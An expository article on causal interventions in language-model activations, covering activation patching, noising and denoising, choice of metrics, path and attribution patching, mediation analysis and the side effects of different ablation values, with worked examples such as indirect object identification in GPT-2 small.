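# Causal interventions on neural network activations and their side effects

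## Neurons, features and what it means to intervene on them

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher gives the network an input, changes one or more of its activations, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the result with that of an unmodified run. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from its input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, they last only as long as the run, so running the model again without the change undoes it completely. Researchers use interventions to find out what different parts of a network do, and developers use them to change how a model behaves.

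In both uses, the change often has effects that nobody intended. Suppose a language model contains a neuron that takes large values on text about poisons and on text about chess. Someone switches the neuron off to stop the model from giving advice on poisons. The advice on poisons gets worse, which is the target effect, but the model's chess also gets worse, which is a side effect. Why this happens depends on what a neuron is and where its output goes.

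### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Given some text, a transformer computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes a paragraph by repeating this step, adding one token to the text each time.

The pass begins with a lookup: each token in the text gets a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. A stack of layers then works on it. Every layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each of these components reads the residual stream and adds a vector of its own. If r is the residual stream, a the combined output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP block, then for layer i, in the notation of Arora,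 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

After the last layer, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything the components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), names this additive form as one reason transformers are convenient to study, because a researcher can ask what a single component contributed and then remove that contribution.

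Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it can attend to and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP block works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of how the two work together to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". The paper notes that real cases are much messier.

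That neuron sits in the hidden layer of an MLP block. In its original form the block computes

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is one neuron. Its value depends on how well h matches the neuron's own row of W₁. The block then multiplies that value by the neuron's own column of W₂ and adds the result to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated block, which computes the value in a slightly more complicated way, but there too each neuron ends up with one value and one outgoing vector.

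Many different inputs can activate a neuron, but it always adds the same vector, scaled up or down. The neuron in the invented case adds this vector whether the text is about arsenic or the Sicilian Defence, so later components can distinguish the two subjects only by using what other neurons and heads have added. Setting the neuron to zero removes its vector from the sum, and every later component computes on what is left.

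The model turns the final residual stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often summarise an intervention's effect by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

### What a correlation leaves open

Researchers usually come to associate a neuron with poisons by running the model on many texts and noting where the neuron's value is high. A more systematic method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The neuron's outgoing vector may have almost no effect on later components, or the neuron may track something that happens to accompany poisons in the sample, such as the vocabulary of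 detective novels.

In a 2021 experiment known as amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had detected in a model's activations, then observed how the model's behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

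Setting the value by hand gets round this problem. The input is the same, the weights are the same, and everything the model computed before that neuron is the same. If the output changes, the change to the neuron caused it. Few experiments on living brains come with so good a control. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as a difference between two runs:

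effect = score(x, with z = z₁) − score(x, with do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the neuron, z₁ is the value the neuron takes on its own and z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it. The "do" comes from the theory of causation and marks a value that the researcher imposed rather than observed. The score can be any measure of the output. Suppose that on a question about mushroom toxins the logit difference is 4 when the invented neuron keeps its own value and 1 when the researcher sets it to zero. The effect is then 3 for that question and that replacement value.

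Such experiments do find single neurons that matter. *TopK Language Models* (2025) tested a neuron that correlational evidence had tied to the concept "work". Adding a constant to the neuron's value at every position while the model continued a story from "Once upon a time" made the story markedly more about work. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the value of one neuron by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas), as if the model had skipped the last step of the reasoning.

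In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that correlate with truth in a model are the ones it uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when judging whether statements were true, and split its activations into thousands of candidate features. They ranked these by how much weight a truth probe gave them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The features on the probe's list did strongly affect the probe's output. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against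 8.5%, so a probe seems to be a poor but not worthless guide to what the model uses.

Intervening on a neuron shows whether the output depends on it, but people easily take the result as evidence of what the neuron represents. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their values were almost the same on every question, so they supplied a constant that the rest of the computation relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about a specific capital such as Paris. The choice of replacement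 value can therefore decide what an experiment seems to find, and if zeroing a neuron reduced answers about poisons, that alone would not show that the neuron represents poisons.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses "component" for the place where a computation happens and "feature" for what the computation is about. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about chess". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along a single coordinate, but the features a model learns need not line up with its coordinates. Some features also don't fit a straight line. Mueller and colleagues mention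 days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. Barez and colleagues treat the straight-line picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and bits of programming code. Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on the neuron affect the model's behaviour on each concept. Under this stricter definition, the neuron for poisons and chess is polysemantic only if switching it off harms the model's performance on both, so the definition itself requires a side effect.

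The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, is superposition. A model has far more features to represent than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents each feature as its own direction, and these directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. A single neuron then responds a little to each of many features. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since a neuron can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

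Single neurons can still be useful to study. In tests on subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that only about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. They got about equally compact results from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to find better units than neurons.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures damage like that in the invented case, using words with two meanings, such as "match", which can mean a contest or a thing for lighting fires. It compares neurons that respond to the word whatever its meaning with neurons that prefer one meaning. Replacing the first group's values with their averages hurt the model's performance on both meanings equally. Doing the same to the second group was 5.5 times as targeted for "match" and 12 times for "light". Across 53 words in GPT-2, an older and smaller model,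 removing the neurons for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. These effects are small, and two meanings of one word are a special case because they share a spelling. Still, as in the invented case about poisons and chess, what an edit spares depends on what the edited neurons respond to.

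### Two purposes, and why side effects matter to both

People switch off a neuron either to find out how a model works or to change what it does. The operation can be identical, but success depends on the goal. A researcher seeking an explanation can accept that the intervention ruins the model's ability to play chess, as long as they know it does, because the next run starts afresh. A developer who wants a model that doesn't discuss poisons may not care whether the neuron "represents" poisons, but the damage to other abilities, such as chess, matters because people will rely on them when they use the edited model.

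Side effects make it unclear why an intervention changed a model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda take the sentence "The Colosseum is in" and list some of what the activations carry: that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation, which removes an activation's information, will disturb the model if the activation matters to any of these. A wrong answer afterwards could mean that the model has lost the information about the Colosseum or that it no longer recognises the text as English. This is a reason to prefer activation patching, which replaces the activation with its value from a run on a second input, carefully chosen so that only one of these things changes. The problem grows with the size of the part removed. Mueller and colleagues note that interventions on whole layers often have effects outside their intended scope. *A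 Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) looked for grammatical knowledge by zeroing hidden states and found that this degraded the model's performance in general instead of isolating its grammar. Choosing individual neurons gave a more precise result.

Side effects can also be evidence of how a model is organized. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to one task, then overwrote them while the model was doing a different task. It excluded cases where the two tasks were the same, since an effect there would have been trivial. If a model's reasoning is modular, overwriting these neurons should mainly harm tasks of the same kind as the first. By that logic, the failed chess games would be the interesting part of the poison experiment, because they would show that the model uses some of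 the same components for poisons and chess.

For the developer, the side effect is a drawback that remains even when the mechanism is known. Barez and colleagues stress that identifying a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an edit that works in one model may fail in another. The side effect is also hard to detect. A test made up of questions about poisons would show the edit working perfectly. The harm to chess would appear only if somebody thought to test chess, and the purpose of the edit would give them no reason to do so.

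## Running an activation patch and reading the result

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, so any change the patch makes to the output comes from that difference, acting through the patched activation. The method requires only three runs and a metric to compare them, but the choice of prompts, patch direction and metric can each change the result.

### The procedure on one task

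A common test case is indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The task suits patching because the answer is a single token, the other name is an obvious wrong answer to compare it with, and the model usually gets it right. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

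Having chosen the behaviour, the researcher writes a second prompt. Here it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". Only one word has changed, and both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one matches a position in the other. The run on the first prompt is the clean run, which shows the behaviour under study, and the run on the second is the corrupted run. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in every run. The experiment then goes as follows:

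1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored clean value. Everything later in the model computes from the new value.
4. Compare the logit difference with those of the first two runs.
5. Undo the change and repeat with the next activation.

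To compare results across prompts, researchers often put the logit difference (LD) on a common scale:

normalised LD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, where the model prefers "John". Patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the difference to 0.7. The normalised score is (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6, so the patch restored 60% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

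Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, and many more if the researcher also patches each token position separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, averaged such a sweep over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with a larger part, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to smaller parts once it is clear where to look.

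Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports such a coarse sweep on this task. In the early layers, the patches that restored the answer were at the second mention of the subject, the only word that differed between the prompts. From about layers 7 and 8 onwards, they were at the last token. Information about who is giving the drink therefore moves directly from one position to the other in those layers. The sweep doesn't show what the model does with the information. The heads in layers 7 and 8 might move the name itself, which later heads then rule out as the answer, or they might move the information that this name has already appeared.

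The pair of prompts also determines which components the sweep can't find. Both prompts are in English, mention Mary and John, and call for a name next. A component that registers only these facts has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Researchers choose the prompts this way deliberately, so they can study how the model picks the name without having to understand how it recognises English. Some unwanted influences remain, such as GPT-2 small's built-in preference for "John", which Nanda puts at about 1 logit, a third of the total difference in that example. Running each pair both ways round, so that each name is the right answer half the time, cancels this preference.

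### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into the corrupted run. Noising does the reverse and puts corrupted values into the clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a three-part circuit (a circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a task). Component C reads from two earlier components, A and B, and produces the answer. A and B both carry the right signal in the clean run, and neither does in the corrupted run.

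| | Denoise A or B alone | Noise A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | No effect, because the other is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of them (OR) | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because the other is still clean |

Someone who only denoised the AND circuit would conclude that neither A nor B mattered, as would someone who only noised the OR circuit. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND, and backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an OR.

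The toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" is an AND circuit, because its neuron responds only to the combination of the copied "Nobel" and the token "Peace". Noising identifies the neuron, the head that copies "Nobel" and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's value brings "Prize" back even though everything before it is still corrupted, because the model computed that value from clean inputs. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the information passes through the patched activation, but much of the computation may have happened earlier.

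Noising and denoising sometimes agree. Wang and colleagues noised four heads in layers 7 and 8 together, using prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Swapping the names should reverse the sign of the logit difference, giving about −3.55 for the swapped prompts, so on the normalised scale the patch left only about 5% of the clean result. Zhang and Nanda restored the same four heads' clean values in corrupted runs and got a normalised score of 1.04, slightly more than full recovery. For this contrast, the four heads are both necessary and sufficient.

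Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity, because there are many uninteresting ways to break a model and few ways to make it give one particular answer. This argument depends on using a metric that distinguishes the right answer from a broken model's output.

### Choosing a metric

Three common metrics are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right.

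A component's effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. If a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit and the other logits stay the same, a probability of 0.1% rises to 0.7%, while one of 30% rises to 76%. A component's apparent importance can therefore depend on what the rest of the model was doing. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks at each token of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when the same patches were measured by logit difference.

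Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the indirect object task, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference detected both heads. When they replaced all the names in the corrupted prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was 0.05% before any patch, and the probability metric missed both heads.

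Accuracy changes only when a patch moves the right answer across a threshold. If the right answer needs 3 more logits to come first, and three components could each add 1, patching them one at a time leaves accuracy unchanged and makes all three look useless. Heimersheim and Nanda find accuracy more suitable for checking a whole proposed circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right. The figure also depends on what counts as right. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. A gap like the one between 99.3% and 79.7% would appear if the first count required the right name to beat only the wrong name and the second required it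 to beat every token in the vocabulary.

The logit difference avoids these problems. It is close to a sum of what each component contributes, and a component that raises the scores of all names equally cancels out. Both papers on good practice recommend it, but it can still mislead, because it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. In the example with Mary and John, the scale runs from −3.5 to 3.5. A patch that damaged the model so badly that it scored both names equally would give a logit difference of 0, which is a normalised score of 0.5, so the patch would seem to have restored half of the behaviour.

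When researchers patch from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum and measure the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", patches at two positions score well. One seems to bring in information about the Eiffel Tower, but Nanda suspects that the other may only destroy information about the Colosseum. Looking at the two logits separately helps to distinguish these cases. It can also be hard to choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one, since many prompts have several plausible continuations and no obvious alternative to the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the runs are done, and looking closely wherever they disagree.

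### Following an effect along one path

Patching a head can change the output of every later component that reads the residual stream, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution to the logits with any resulting changes in later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It changes what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) while keeping other routes unchanged.

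To measure a head's direct effect on the output, "Interpretability in the Wild" first stored activations from the original prompt and from a second prompt with three unrelated names. It then reran the original prompt, replacing the output of that head, the sender, with its output from the second prompt and holding every other attention head at its original output. The change could reach the receiver, here the final residual stream, only through the residual stream or through MLP blocks. It recorded the receiver's value, then ran the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to that value, let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measured the logit difference.

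Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raised the right name's score. They attend mostly to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, so the team called them name movers. The team then investigated why these heads attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head's query, a vector computed at the current position, is compared with a key computed at each position it can attend to, and the results determine how much it attends to each one. Using path patching into the name movers' queries, the team found the four heads in layers 7 and 8. When these four passed on the wrong information, the name movers paid more attention to the repeated name. The team called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject) because they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. Working backwards, Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads.

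Ordinary patching, which replaces the activations of whole components, couldn't have established these connections. Suppose head A affects the output, and so does a later head B that reads from A. A may affect the output through B, or it may act directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because A has a direct connection to the output only in the second case.

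Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to claims about any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the claim that some of these paths don't matter, a researcher replaces x with a different input on those paths and leaves the others alone. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

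One test of path patching looked at induction, in which a model continues a repeated piece of text. A well-known explanation involves two heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer model, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, so the original explanation was incomplete. Testing every pair of components can take a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

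### Attribution patching

Even ordinary patching takes a lot of compute in a large model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes. For denoising, the estimate is

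effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the activation, m is the metric, and ∂m/∂a is the gradient in the corrupted run. For a single neuron, this is the distance the patch would move the neuron's value multiplied by the slope of the metric at the starting point. For a vector, it is the sum of these products over all the entries. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope for every activation in the model. The whole sweep therefore takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Nanda puts the saving in the GPT-2 XL example at about 30,000 times.

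The formula treats the model as linear between the two runs, so it works best for small changes. On the indirect object task, Nanda found that it matched real patching well for the outputs of individual heads but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. The formula also misses cases where two activations must change together, as does patching one activation at a time.

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the estimate wrongly ranks as unimportant, and found two common causes. The first is saturation. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and it barely responds to its inputs near either end. Suppose that changing one key moves the score behind an attention weight from −6 to 2, and that the weight follows the usual S-shaped curve. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88, but the straight-line estimate predicts a rise of only 0.02, because the slope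 at −6 is about 0.0025.

The second cause is cancellation. A component may raise the metric directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later components, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, it gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

To handle saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the later steps. To handle cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which breaks up the balance between the two parts, and average the sizes of the results. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, the basic estimate found the most important components with much less compute than the other methods they tried, and the corrections improved it further. They use the estimate only as a filter, and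 then actually patch the top-ranked components. This reveals which components the estimate overrated, but those it underrated may never be patched.

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), later methods apply the same estimate to connections between components, and some replace the single slope with gradients integrated between the two runs, which reduces the error from assuming a straight line.

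### Origins in mediation analysis

Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may help a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has effects of its own. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through aspirin. This is easier with a language model than with a patient, because a researcher can run the same model with and without an intervention, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug.

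In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has for "man", which researchers now call activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

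In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them, so much of the effect passed through a small part of the model.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar method, causal tracing, to look for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. They then restored single clean activations, which makes causal tracing a form of denoising. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at only the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP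 blocks seemed to matter more than attention there, recovering up to 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

The team took this as evidence that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. Zhang and Nanda later found a much weaker peak in those layers when they corrupted the prompt by substituting another subject instead of adding noise, so where recall appears to happen depends partly on the kind of corruption.

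### What one result supports

A patching result shows that an activation affected a particular metric, on particular prompts, against a particular contrast. Three results for the S-inhibition heads, with the same original prompts and metric, show how much the contrast matters. Patching the heads from prompts with the names' roles swapped lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. When Wang and colleagues took the heads' values from prompts with different names in the same positions, it fell only to 2.45. When they kept the same subject but exchanged the positions of the two names in the first clause, it fell to −0.99. Together, these results suggest that the heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

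A poorly chosen contrast can also hide important components. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, patching single heads and measuring the logit difference detected only one of the three name movers. But nearly all the variants they tried detected all three when they changed the two names in the first clause instead.

The choice of prompts also limits the result. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that would confuse the model. Before the sentence about the gift, they inserted one that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appear twice. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. In the confusing prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original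 prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the claim, because an explanation that fits one set of inputs will often fail on another.

Patching on one task doesn't show what the same components do in other tasks. Nanda describes a head in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. The head continues repeated text in one part of the task and attends to the previous token in another, so anyone who tested only one part would have thought it did only one thing. The indirect object experiments also don't show what the S-inhibition heads do in a recipe or a news report, so a developer can't use them to predict what else would change if those heads were switched off.

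## Choosing the value that replaces the activation

The patches in the Mary and John experiments mostly took their values from a second, matched prompt. Researchers often have no such prompt, or want to remove a component's contribution altogether, so they need another value. Replacing the activation deletes information about the current input, which is usually the purpose, but it also gives every later component a new value to compute with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing.

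In the table below, a(x) is the activation on the current input x, h is the residual stream at one position, d is a feature's direction, and f is that feature's current value.

| Method | New value | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the output depends on the component's contribution at all |
| Mean ablation | average of a(x′) over a dataset | Whether it matters how this input differs from the average |
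| Resampling | a(x′) for a random input x′ | The same, with a value that really occurs |
| Matched replacement | a(x*), where x* differs from x in one respect | Whether the component passes on that difference |
| Noise | a(x) + ε, with ε random | Whether the exact value matters |
| Steering | h + λv, with direction v and strength λ | Whether a push along v can produce a behaviour |
| Scaling a feature | h + (s − 1)·f·d | How behaviour changes when the feature is s times as strong |
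| Fixing a feature | h + (c − f)·d | What the model does when the feature is always at level c |

### One neuron, three answers

The invented neuron for poisons and chess has a value of 6 on a question about whether the death cap is poisonous, and the logit difference is 4. Suppose each unit of the neuron's value adds 0.5 to the logit difference. The neuron's average value over ordinary text is 4, and its value on the same question about an edible mushroom is 5.5.

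| Replacement | Neuron's value | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Matched prompt | 5.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing makes the neuron look important, but two thirds of that effect comes from removing a contribution the neuron also makes on average text. Mean ablation keeps that contribution and removes only what is specific to this input, which could be only that the text is about mushrooms. Using the value from the matched prompt shows that the neuron hardly distinguishes a deadly mushroom from an edible one. Yavuz's 12 neurons followed the same pattern, since they mattered when set to zero but not when given their values from other capital questions.

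With resampling, the effect depends on which random text is drawn. If the neuron's value on that text is 2, the effect is 2, and if the value is 7, the effect is −0.5. The average over many draws approaches the mean-ablation effect of 1, but only because this example is linear.

Mean ablation can also remove too little to be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in models trained to reason, splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation for the current input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and in preliminary tests this often barely distinguished the groups of heads being compared. The paper therefore replaced the whole output with zeros, and treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

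### How much the choice matters

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same when a component's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found the 1% of units that responded most to a given point of grammar in each of seven models, and replaced their activations with zeros or with an average from grammatical sentences. In five models, the average was around 0.0001 or smaller, and the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero.

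Broad findings often stay the same whichever replacement value is used. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that mattered for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found the same modular pattern in one model whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values from contrasting prompts.

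The size of an effect is much less stable. Li and Janson looked for the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the activation set to a, intact model)

where L measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Like zero, this constant contains no information about the current input, so both delete everything the component had to pass on. If zero does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the damage from the optimal constant was 11% of the damage from zero, 18% of that from a random input's value and 33% of that from the mean. By definition the optimal constant can't do worse than the other three, so the direction of this result was certain in advance. Its size was not, and it suggests that most of what zero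 ablation measured for a typical component was the effect of the zero.

The choice of replacement value can determine whether a circuit looks good. Li and Janson took the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand, replaced everything outside it, and compared it with circuits found by an automatic search. With means, random values or matched values, the search found smaller circuits for which replacing everything else did 84–85% less damage. With optimal constants, the damage was only 29% less for the best circuit of the same size.

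The constant used in optimal ablation depends on the task used to find it, and the search doesn't restrict it to the range of values the component normally takes. Matched replacement avoids much of the spoofing because most of the input stays the same. But the replacement value still contains whatever the two prompts share, and many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt.

### Noise or another word

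Researchers who corrupt the input face a similar choice. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, which requires no second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", by restoring clean activations in both kinds of corrupted run.

In an experiment on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring MLP layers at a time were restored at the last token of the subject. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hardly visible with word replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

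But noise doesn't always exaggerate. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, word replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper. In a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", the two methods picked out mostly different heads, and word replacement's agreed better with earlier work.

The indirect object task suggests why. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads did the same with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after the swap, but brought it to only 0.49 on the normalised scale after noise. The noise had apparently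 disrupted the name movers as well as removing the information they needed. It also made head 0.10, which normally helps to detect the repeated name, look harmful to the task.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss earlier results obtained with noise. They recommend word replacement whenever the two prompts can be aligned token by token. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise, because the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise.

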